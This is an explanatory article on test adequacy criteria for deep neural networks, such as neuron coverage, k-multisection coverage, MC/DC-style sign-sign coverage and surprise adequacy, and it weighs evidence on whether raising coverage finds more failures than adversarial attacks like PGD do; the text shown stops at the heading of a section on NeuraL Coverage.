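# Raising test adequacy in deep neural network testing, and why success has been limited

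## What test adequacy means for a neural network

A test suite is a set of inputs run through a system to find failures. The suite is adequate if passing it gives good reason to trust the system. For ordinary programs, engineers have long judged adequacy by measuring how much of the code a suite executes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) carried this idea over to neural networks. Researchers have since proposed dozens of comparable measures, along with tools that generate new inputs to raise a suite's scores on them. Researchers dispute whether the measures help find more failures, and much of the evidence is unfavourable.

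### A digit classifier and its failures

A deep neural network is a function built from layers of small computing units called neurons. LeNet-5, for example, is a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Pei and colleagues trained a version with 268 neurons on MNIST, a public collection of digit images with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels and enters the network as 784 brightness values. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to neurons in the next layer. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, and an activation of zero has no influence on the next layer. The last layer yields ten probabilities, one per digit,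 and the most probable digit is the network's answer. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. It adjusts them little by little to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct digit a low probability.

This LeNet-5 classified 98.96% of the test images correctly and failed on the other 104. A failure is a single input on which the output is wrong. Counting failures requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. For MNIST, the oracle is a human label on every image, but labels are expensive, and a newly generated image has none. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) describe two substitutes in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*. Testers can run several models built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error, as Pei and colleagues did, though all the models may make the same mistake. Or they can check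 the output against a rule for how it should respond to a change in the input. For example, a model that reads an image as a 7 should still do so when the image is slightly darker.

A fault is a defect, and one fault can cause many failures. It may be in the program code or, as Marijan and Gotlieb point out, come from the training data. Pei and colleagues planted a training data fault when they trained another LeNet-5 on a copy of MNIST in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. Every 9 that such a network classifies as a 1 because of the bad labels is a separate failure, but there is only one fault to repair. Researchers do not distinguish the two terms very well. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, list misclassified inputs, coding errors and badly chosen training settings among the things researchers have called faults.

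### Adequacy in ordinary software

An adequacy criterion defines what a test suite must exercise before testing counts as sufficient. Kim and colleagues take their definition from Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt's standard one, in which a criterion is one or more rules that completely and unambiguously specify what a set of tests must do. Coverage is the degree to which a suite meets these requirements, usually expressed as a percentage.

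The two most familiar criteria are statement coverage, the share of executable statements that the test suite runs, and branch coverage, the share of possible decision outcomes that it exercises. Suppose a program brightens an image if it is too dark, then passes it to the classifier. A single dark image runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is 50% because the program never skips the brightening step. Adding a well-lit image to the suite raises branch coverage to 100%.

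The case for such criteria is that a test cannot find a bug in code it never runs. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random input has about one chance in four billion of hitting it, but a branch coverage report would show that a branch is untested. However, a test can run a faulty line without exposing the error. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give this as the reason statement coverage is one of the weaker criteria. The US aviation regulator requires a stricter one for the most critical software in aircraft.

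Kim and colleagues set out three properties that a coverage measure should have, all of which statement and branch coverage possess:

- Coverage never falls when testers add tests. If suite $X$ is contained in suite $Y$, then $f(X) \leq f(Y)$, where $f$ is the coverage measure. A redundant test may add nothing, but it cannot undo what earlier tests exercised.
- Coverage does not depend on the order in which the tests run.
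- Coverage has a known maximum. Without one there is no percentage to report and no point at which the criterion tells a developer to stop. (In practice developers often settle for less than 100%, since some requirements are impossible to meet or not worth the effort.)

These sound too obvious to need stating, but some of the criteria proposed for networks lack them.

### From code to neurons

Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how thoroughly LeNet-5 has been tested, because every image passes through the same fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. Pei and colleagues measured code coverage on fifteen networks, including image classifiers, steering models and malware detectors. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of code in each network, and for most of the networks a single input was enough.

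A more basic problem is that code coverage does not measure a network's weights. The LeNet-5 trained on clean labels and the one trained on corrupted labels can run the same code and differ only in their weights. Any test suite then gets the same code coverage on both, even though one of them has learned to misread 9s.

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed treating neurons roughly as testers treat statements, since a neuron, like a statement, transforms the output of earlier ones and passes it on. They measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one test input. With a threshold of 0.75 on activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ten inputs that had covered all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons, and on three large image classifiers they covered 1.5% or less. Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, therefore still had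 room to rise.

Their argument for caring about uncovered neurons is similar to the example of the rare 32-bit number. A network might sort pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a face for a car whenever both neurons are strongly active, ordinary photographs will hardly ever reveal the error, because few people have red noses. A search that pushes neurons into unusual activity might reveal it by producing a picture of a clown.

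The analogy between activating a neuron and running a statement is loose, though the reasoning is plausible. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that running a new statement is a discrete event that exercises new functionality, whereas a neuron crossing a threshold may not be such an event. A network's behaviour varies continuously with its input, and its meaning may lie in the whole pattern of activations. The clown example also shows a weakness of the simplest measure, because a suite with one picture of a nose and another of a red car would activate both neurons but miss the failure.

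Researchers have nonetheless built on the analogy. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, states the assumption behind work on generating tests, which is that a suite that exercises more of the model's range of behaviour is more likely to uncover errors. This is an empirical claim, and the definition of coverage does not guarantee it.

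### Adversarial inputs and projected gradient descent

Adversarial attacks are a strong competitor to any other method of finding failures in networks, and they make no use of coverage. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the network err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that making one takes little computation. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel (the gradient) and moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and a change of 0.25 per pixel, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read such images easily.

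The attack works because many small changes add up. If a neuron is connected to all 784 pixels with weights of equal size $m$, moving every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction shifts its weighted sum by $0.25 \times 784 \times m = 196m$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} \times m = 7m$. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that the expected effect of random noise along any given direction is zero. Random alteration and deliberate attack are therefore very different baselines, even under the same limit.

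The perturbation limit, usually written $\epsilon$, is the most that any pixel may change. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that the digit stays recognisable, the altered image keeps the label of the seed input, the existing image from which the attacker started. That label then serves as the oracle.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Each step is

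$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the seed image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_{x^t} L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, the sign function keeps only the direction of that change, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns any pixel that has passed the limit to that limit. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a pixel that starts at 0.40 and increases at every step reaches 0.65 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 0.70, so the projection returns it to 0.65.

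An attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and may restart several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final loss was nearly the same every time, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. Testers with access to a model's weights and some labelled images can often produce many failures this way, so anyone proposing a coverage-based generator has to show that it offers something more.

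### Coverage, failures and reliability

Research on neural network testing tends to conflate three claims. For LeNet-5, these would be that test suite B covers more of the network than suite A, that B triggers more failures, and that the network is more reliable after testing with B. The first can be checked from the activations alone, without labels, but the second requires an oracle. The third concerns images the network has not yet processed, and neither coverage nor the number of failures is enough to establish it.

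High coverage and finding faults don't always go together. Kim and colleagues observe that in ordinary software, one test that exposes a bug typically has lower coverage than a broad suite on which everything passes. Similarly, a network can fail on every input in a suite made up entirely of successful PGD attacks, while most ordinary handwriting remains untested.

A search for failures shows that they exist but not how common they are in use, so the number found does not measure reliability. LeNet-5 misreads about 1% of ordinary test digits, even if PGD generates a thousand images that fool it. A thousand failures also do not imply a thousand faults, because, as Pei and colleagues warn, tiny changes to one failing image yield many more with the same root cause. Marijan and Gotlieb trace part of the confusion to vocabulary, because machine-learning researchers mostly use "testing" to mean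 estimating accuracy, while software testers use it more broadly to include hunting for faults.

Reliability can improve if developers use the failures to repair the model, normally by retraining it. Yan and colleagues describe a similar process for ordinary software, where more coverage exposes more bugs, developers fix them and quality rises. In neural networks, they did not find a steady relation between coverage and quality, which they measured as accuracy under attack.

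Even for ordinary software, researchers dispute whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 suites, at fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, by sampling at random from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They scored each suite by how many deliberately damaged copies of the program it detected. Much of the apparent benefit of coverage came from having more tests. Across suites of all sizes, coverage and detection mostly rose together, but among suites of equal size the correlation was weaker, generally low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the rank correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero, while for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

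Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, dispute the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that coverage and size are so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, and that no developer sets out to write a random suite of exactly 100 tests. They instead built suites for 231 real bugs by adding a test only if it covered something new, and compared these with random suites of the same size. The coverage-based suites were more likely to catch the bug. But when the researchers shrank suites that caught the bug while keeping full coverage, detection fell substantially.

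In ordinary software, coverage therefore seems to be a decent guide to which test to add next, but poor evidence that testing is finished. It is also poor evidence of this for neural networks. Finding out whether it helps choose their next test requires comparisons like those Chen and colleagues made against random suites of equal size, with PGD as a further and much harder baseline.

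## Criteria that count neuron activations

Neuron coverage is one of a family of criteria that measure the activity of a network's neurons while a test suite runs. Some count neurons whose output passes a threshold. Others count ranges of output, extreme values, the most active neurons in a layer, or pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers.

### Neuron coverage

Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the test suite and $\phi(x,n)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. Neuron coverage at threshold $t$ is

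$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N \mid \exists x\in T:\ \phi(x,n)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

The numerator counts the neurons that pass the threshold on at least one input. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* says "for all inputs", but Pei and colleagues count one input as enough in their experiments. The measure is meant to estimate how many of a network's learned rules a test suite exercises.

Take a layer of four neurons with outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and a suite of two inputs:

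| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Input B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A neuron counts as covered if its highest output across the test suite passes the threshold. With the same network and suite, coverage is 4/4 at a threshold of 0.25. It falls to 3/4 at 0.5, where neuron 3 no longer passes, and to 2/4 at 0.75, where neuron 4 no longer passes either.

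Real neurons do not share a common scale, so Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs where layers had different ranges. For each input, they set the least active neuron in a layer to 0 and the most active to 1. The outputs for input A then become (1, 0, 0.25, 0.625). In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object that this discards the strength of the response. An input with outputs ten times weaker, (0.09, 0.01, 0.03, 0.06), gets the same rescaled numbers. They also object to using one threshold for every neuron, because some neurons have a low average output that hardly varies, and even a modest threshold makes these look impossible to cover.

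### Ranges, extremes and the most active neurons

Ma and colleagues' alternative is to judge each neuron against its own record. They run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. They treat values inside this range as the neuron's main function and values outside it as corner cases, and they expect defects in both. (A full distribution of each neuron's outputs would say more, but they considered it too expensive to compute for large networks.)

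*k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) measures how thoroughly a suite explores the normal range. It divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n,\dots,S_k^n$ and takes the share that the suite reaches:

$$KMNC(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S_i^n \mid \exists x\in T:\ \phi(x,n)\in S_i^n\}|}{k\times|N|}$$

Suppose the outputs of all four neurons above ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and $k=2$. Neurons 1, 2 and 4 each have one output in the lower half and one in the upper half. Both outputs of neuron 3 are in the lower half. The suite reaches seven of the eight sections, so KMNC is 7/8.

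Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) deal with the values outside the range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test input pushes above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some input pushes below $\text{low}_n$. Then

$$NBC(T)=\frac{|U|+|L|}{2\times|N|},\qquad SNAC(T)=\frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

In the example, NBC and SNAC are both zero because no output leaves the range from 0 to 1. If neuron 1 had never exceeded 0.85 in training, input A would take it out of range, and NBC would be 1/8 and SNAC 1/4.

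SNAC ignores the lower side because interpretability research had suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful patterns. Separating the two sides is also practical, because a rectified linear unit never outputs less than zero. If its lowest output in training was zero, no test can push it lower. This seems to reduce measured boundary coverage considerably. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range by half a standard deviation on both sides, the MNIST test images gave LeNet-5 an NBC of 1.7% and a SNAC of 3.4%. NBC is half of SNAC when no neuron has gone below its range. A network made up of such units therefore cannot reach full boundary coverage, and its real maximum is probably nearer 50%.

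The last two criteria compare neurons within a layer. Let $\text{top}_k(x,i)$ be the $k$ neurons with the largest outputs in layer $i$ on input $x$, in a network with $l$ layers. Top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are ever among the top $k$ in their layer, and top-*k* neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of distinct combinations of top neurons across all layers:

$$TKNC(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{1\le i\le l}\text{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

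$$TKNP(T,k)=|\{(\text{top}_k(x,1),\dots,\text{top}_k(x,l)) \mid x\in T\}|$$

In the example, neuron 1 has the highest activation on input A and neuron 2 on input B, so top-1 coverage is 2/4. The top two are neurons 1 and 4 on A and neurons 2 and 3 on B, so top-2 coverage is 4/4. Both cases give two patterns. TKNC is based on the idea that the most active neurons in each layer indicate the network's main functions, and the patterns are meant to distinguish the ways these neurons combine.

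TKNP is a count rather than a percentage, and it lacks the known maximum that a coverage measure should have. The number of conceivable patterns is finite but enormous for any real network, and nobody knows how many of them inputs can produce.

### What adversarial inputs do to coverage

Ma and colleagues tested these criteria on three LeNet digit classifiers and two large image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then added adversarial images and measured again. For LeNet-5 they made four sets of 10,000 adversarial images, each with a different attack: the one-step gradient attack, an iterated version close to PGD, the targeted attack JSMA, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. The right-hand column shows the lowest and highest results across the four sets.

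| Criterion, on LeNet-5 | 10,000 test images | With 10,000 adversarial images added |
|---|---|---|
| KMNC, 1,000 sections | 68.5% | 71.2–73.8% |
| KMNC, 10,000 sections | 37.2% | 46.0–48.8% |
| NBC | 8.6% | 9.1–13.4% |
| SNAC | 14.9% | 14.9–23.5% |
| Top-1 coverage | 49.3% | 51.9–53.7% |
| Top-1 patterns | 1,136 | 1,775–2,141 |
| Top-3 patterns | 9,684 | 19,157–19,361 |

Coverage rose in nearly every case, although the added images also doubled the size of the test suite. The relative increases in NBC and SNAC tended to be larger on the two large image classifiers. On ResNet-50, for example, the iterated attack raised NBC from 4.1% to 11.5% and SNAC from 4.7% to 13.1%. Simple neuron coverage hardly changed at any of the four thresholds that Ma and colleagues tried, from 0 to 0.75. They took this as a sign that it is too coarse to distinguish inputs that a network handles correctly from inputs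 that fool it.

Ma and colleagues concluded that raising coverage on their criteria could improve the chance of finding defects. Their experiment does not establish this. It shows that adding adversarial images tends to raise coverage, but not that raising coverage tends to produce failures, which is what a tester wants to know. They themselves caution that higher coverage need not reveal new defects.

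The CW attack was an exception even in the direction that Ma and colleagues tested. The 10,000 CW images made for LeNet-5 left its SNAC unchanged at 14.9%, and a separate set made for VGG-19 raised that network's NBC only from 2.8% to 2.9%. Ma and colleagues suggest that CW changes images so little that the neurons barely react. But CW was arguably the most effective of the four attacks at fooling networks with minimal changes, so a tester who kept only inputs that raised SNAC would have discarded its images.

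### Criteria modelled on aviation software

All the criteria so far treat neurons separately or rank them within a layer, so they ignore how one layer affects the next. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues tried to capture this effect by adapting modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). NASA developed MC/DC, and aviation guidance prescribes it for the most critical software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself.

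Suppose a program acts only if $a>3$ or $b=0$, and also $c\neq 4$. Four tests are enough:

| Test | $a>3$ | $b=0$ | $c\neq4$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough to make every condition, and the decision, both true and false. But all three conditions change between them, so we can't tell which one changed the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether $a>3$, and the decision changes, so that condition independently affects the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for $b=0$, and tests 1 and 4 for $c\neq4$.

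Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A rectified linear unit is off if its weighted sum is negative and on otherwise, which gives it something like a true and a false state. Under their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if three things hold between them:

- the condition neuron switches on or off;
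- every other neuron in its layer stays as it was;
- the decision neuron switches too.

Coverage is the share of all such pairs for which the suite contains two suitable inputs. In a small network that Sun and colleagues use as an illustration, two inputs give these weighted sums:

| Input | Condition neuron | Second neuron in its layer | Third neuron in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
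| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

The condition neuron switches off, the other two keep their state (a sum of exactly 0 counts as on), and the decision neuron switches off, so the pair is covered.

However, the condition neuron did not cause the switch. The decision neuron gives its three inputs weights of 2, −7 and 1. Its sum fell to −14 entirely because the second neuron's output rose from 0 to 2. If the condition neuron alone had switched off, the sum would have been 0 and the decision neuron would have stayed on. Sign-sign coverage fixes whether each of the other neurons is on or off but lets its output vary, so it tests independent influence less strictly than MC/DC.

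Sun and colleagues add three variants, because a network can change a great deal without any neuron switching:

| Criterion | Layer with the condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the condition neuron switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | The condition neuron's value changes, but no neuron switches | Switches |
| Sign-value | Only the condition neuron switches | Its value changes, but it does not switch |
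| Value-value | The condition neuron's value changes, but no neuron switches | Its value changes, but it does not switch |

The tester decides how large a change in value has to be. In the experiments, the decision neuron's value had to at least double for sign-value coverage and increase at least fivefold for value-value coverage, with no minimum for the condition neuron. The variants are meant to steer testing towards places where a small change in one layer has a large effect in the next, since adversarial inputs exploit this sensitivity.

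These criteria scale badly, mainly because they count pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. If layer $i$ has $s_i$ neurons, a fully connected network with $l$ layers has $\sum_{i=2}^{l} s_i\times s_{i-1}$ such pairs. Two adjacent layers with 100 neurons each have 10,000 pairs, and two with 10,000 neurons each have 100 million.

Each pair also needs its own two inputs, and these are hard to find by chance. Sun and colleagues start from an existing image and fix which neurons are on and off. The network then reduces to linear equations, and a standard solver can search for the nearest second image that meets the requirement. On one digit classifier with 260 hidden neurons, a solver call took 0.58 to 0.91 seconds, depending on the layer. That network has 12,793 pairs between its hidden layers, so one call per pair would take more than two and a half hours. This is feasible, but the method does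 not extend to very large networks or to activation functions that curve smoothly.

One shortcut is to keep only the ten strongest incoming connections of each decision neuron, which gave comparable results on the digit classifiers. For VGG-16, a large image classifier, Sun and colleagues replaced the solver with a gradient search that can miss solutions, grouped neurons into sets, and tested 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, so the search finds failures, but testing 2,000 random pairs does not show that a suite is adequate for the whole network.

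### Where the counting breaks down

At low thresholds, neuron coverage reaches its maximum after very few inputs. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found that two inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0, since most inputs activate all of its neurons. Many more failures turned up after the criterion had been met. Yan and colleagues report that their original training data already reached 100% at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, so no new input could raise the score.

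Raising the threshold leaves room for the score to improve, but the score then depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Pei and colleagues found that the entire MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7% of LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0.75, although two inputs can fully cover the same type of network at a lower threshold. No theory establishes which threshold is right. High thresholds may also require activations that are barely possible. When Pei and colleagues timed how long their generator took to reach full coverage, they left out the fully connected layers of the image and driving networks because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

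The number of sections plays the same role in KMNC. On LeNet-5, the same 10,000 test images scored 68.5% with 1,000 sections per neuron and 37.2% with 10,000. This is partly because one input can reach at most one section of each neuron, so KMNC can never exceed $|T|/k$. With 10,000 sections, a suite of 1,000 inputs cannot score above 10%.

Top-*k* patterns have a similar problem. Nearly every image can produce a new pattern, and the criterion then does little more than count images. The 10,000 images in the MNIST test set produced 9,684 top-3 patterns on LeNet-5, and a sample of 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns on ResNet-50 even with $k=1$.

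Yan and colleagues object that activating a neuron, unlike running a statement, may not exercise new functionality. A better choice of threshold would not answer this objection. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input. As evidence, they ran 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of images of different digits through LeNet-5. Each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

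So activation patterns carry information about what the network is processing. But images of different digits share more than half of their active neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron represents a separate rule. Pei and colleagues themselves note that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular feature.

With a cut-off, a small change in a neuron's output can also count as new coverage. In the four-neuron example with a threshold of 0.35, neuron 3 becomes covered when its output rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Whether this affects the network's answer depends on the later layers, which neuron coverage does not take into account.

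### Finer criteria and what they cost

Defenders of the approach mostly accept that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy, and they propose more demanding criteria. Sun and colleagues compared criteria on ten networks that classify digits. They started with test images of the digit 0 only, then added the 1s, the 2s and so on. They assumed that a suite containing one of the ten digits exercises about a tenth of the network's functions. The 0s alone brought both neuron coverage and two-section KMNC above 90% on every network. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose roughly in line with the number of digits.

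This is probably the best evidence that a finer criterion measures something useful, but the number of images grew along with the variety of digits. Each new digit added about 1,000 images, and sign-sign coverage compares images two at a time, so going from 1,000 images to 10,000 gives it about a hundred times as many comparisons. A control with 10,000 images of a single digit would have shown how much of the increase in coverage came from variety.

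A test suite that meets a more demanding criterion also meets the easier one. For example, a suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage, at a threshold of 0, of every layer after the first hidden layer, because each neuron in those layers must have switched on or off between two inputs and so was on for one of them. But the suite won't necessarily find more failures.

Sekhon proposed a criterion based on triplets, made up of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. The test suite must produce all four on/off combinations for every pair of neurons in a triplet. The criterion therefore counts combinations within a layer, which sign-sign coverage does not. Ten random inputs reached 8.9% coverage on average across the three LeNet networks. With 550 inputs from a guided search, coverage rose to 31%, while the same search reached 98.5% neuron coverage.

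Of those 550 inputs, 483 made the networks disagree. Sekhon compares this 87.8% rate with the 11% that Sun and colleagues' method achieved on networks of similar size. The comparison is weak evidence about the criteria, because the two methods also generated inputs differently and used different oracles.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. The 550 inputs reached only 11.6% on LeNet-1. Sekhon attributes this to nearly all inputs switching every neuron on, which makes combinations with a neuron off rare. Some of these combinations may be impossible. If so, the percentage understates how much of the achievable behaviour a suite has exercised, and testers could waste time searching for inputs that don't exist.

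The computation required rises quickly as criteria become more detailed. On LeNet-5, neuron coverage has 268 items to check, KMNC with 1,000 sections has 268,000, and Sekhon's criterion has 651,720 triplets. Updating the triplet coverage took 2.08 seconds on average, so if each image needs one update, the MNIST test set would take almost six hours, even though LeNet-5 is tiny by modern standards. Sekhon left the question of larger networks open.

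The most demanding of these criteria, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage, requires an input for every pattern of on and off neurons across the whole network. It would capture the combinations that neuron coverage misses, but 268 neurons allow up to $2^{268}$ patterns, a number with 81 digits, and Sun and colleagues consider the criterion computationally intractable.

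## Criteria based on the distribution of activations

Counting criteria reduce each neuron's output to a few states, such as on or off, so an output just above the neuron's training maximum counts the same as one far above it. Two later criteria use the activation values of many neurons together. Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. NeuraL Coverage (NLC) measures how widely activations spread across a test suite and how neurons' activations vary together.

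### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, start from the idea that networks are more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. For every training input, they record the activation trace, the vector of neuron outputs in a chosen layer. The more a test input's trace differs from these, the more surprising the input is. A good test suite, in their view, ranges from familiar inputs to very unusual ones but excludes irrelevant ones. A photograph of a traffic sign might be very surprising for a network that classifies animals, but testing with it would be of little use.

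The likelihood version of the measure estimates how densely the training traces surround the new one. It places a small bell curve on each training trace and averages their heights at the new trace:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i\in T}K_H\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big),\qquad LSA(x)=-\log \hat f(x)$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the activation trace of input $x$, $K_H$ is the bell curve with width set by $H$, and $T$ is the set of training inputs. For a classifier, $T$ contains only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as $x$, because an image may be typical of the training inputs overall but unusual among those classified as a 7.

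For example, a network might classify two training images as 7s, with traces (1, 1) and (2, 1) in a layer of two neurons. Using only the first neuron, and bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, keeps the arithmetic short. A new image with an output of 1.5, between the two training values, has a density of 0.35 and a surprise of 1.0. An output of 4 gives a surprise of 3.5, and an output of 10 gives 33.6. Strong neuron activation coverage would treat 4 and 10 alike, since both exceed the training maximum.

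The distance version uses the nearest traces instead of a density. Let $x_a$ be the training input with the closest trace to $x$ in the same class, and $x_b$ the input from any other class whose trace is closest to that of $x_a$. Then

$$DSA(x)=\frac{\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\|}$$

Suppose a network classifies a new image with the trace (2, 4) as a 7. The closest training image of a 7 has the trace (2, 1), which is 3 away. The training image of another class nearest to that 7 is a 1 with the trace (6, 1), which is 4 away from the 7. The new image's surprise is the first distance divided by the second, or 3/4. If its trace were (2, 2), its surprise would be 1/4.

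Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide by the gap between classes to estimate how close an input is to the class boundary. The ratio captures this only partly because it ignores direction. Images at (4, 1) and (2, 3) are both 2 away from the nearest 7, so both score 0.5, even though the first is halfway between the 7 and the 1 and the second is off to the side. The distance version also requires classes, so it doesn't suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

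More surprising images do seem to be harder to classify. Accuracy was lower on test images with higher surprise, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial images also tended to be more surprising than ordinary ones. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained a simple detector to tell the two apart from surprise alone, and measured how often it would rank a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. With the distance version of surprise computed over all neurons, the detector scored 97.0–99.4% on MNIST and 71.7–92.8% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

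The choice of layer can greatly affect detection. On MNIST, the detector using the likelihood version scored 99.5% against Carlini-Wagner images with the first activation layer but 38.0% with the last hidden layer, where these images were less surprising than ordinary test images. Deeper layers tended to work better for the distance version on CIFAR-10. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found no such pattern for the likelihood version.

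### Surprise coverage and the retraining result

Surprise belongs to a single input. To score a test suite, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper bound $U$, divide the range from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal bins, and take the share of bins that contain at least one input:

$$SC(X)=\frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{i \;\middle|\; \exists x\in X:\ SA(x)\in\left(U\cdot\tfrac{i-1}{n},\ U\cdot\tfrac{i}{n}\right]\right\}\right|$$

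With $U=2$ and four bins, each bin is 0.5 wide. The images above with surprise values of 1/4 and 3/4 fall into different bins, so coverage is 50%. With $U=4$ they share a bin and coverage is 25%. The tester has to choose the upper bound $U$ and the number of bins by hand. For the likelihood version, Kim, Feldt and Yoo used an upper bound of 2,000 on their digit classifier and 5 on one of their steering networks.

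Because of the bins, surprise coverage never falls when tests are added, does not depend on their order and has a known maximum. However, each input can fill only one bin, so with the 1,000 bins that Kim, Feldt and Yoo used, a suite needs at least 1,000 inputs to reach full coverage. This affects any comparison between suites of different sizes.

The best-known result for surprise adequacy is an improvement in accuracy of up to 77.5% through retraining. It comes from the MNIST classifier and images altered by the one-step gradient attack. Kim, Feldt and Yoo divided the range of surprise into four overlapping parts, drew 100 adversarial images at random from each, and trained the network on them for five more passes. They then measured accuracy on all the images from that attack and averaged over 20 runs:

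| Images for retraining came from | Accuracy, distance version | Accuracy, likelihood version |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Lowest quarter of the surprise range | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Lowest half | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| Lowest three quarters | 26.4% | 29.7% |
| Full range | 27.7% | 23.7% |

The 77.5% is the relative increase from 15.6% to 27.7% in the distance column, a gain of 12 percentage points. The retrained network still misclassified almost three quarters of the adversarial images. With the likelihood version, on the same network and attack, the full range gave the worst result of the four. Across all 23 combinations of network, attack and surprise measure, the full range was best in 13, but in none of the three that involved a steering network.

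The experiment also had no separate baseline that ignored surprise. Drawing images at random from the full range is close to random selection, since it excludes only images above the upper bound. The experiment therefore suggests that retraining only on unsurprising adversarial images is often a poor choice, but it does not show that selecting images by surprise works better than selecting them at random.

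### NeuraL Coverage

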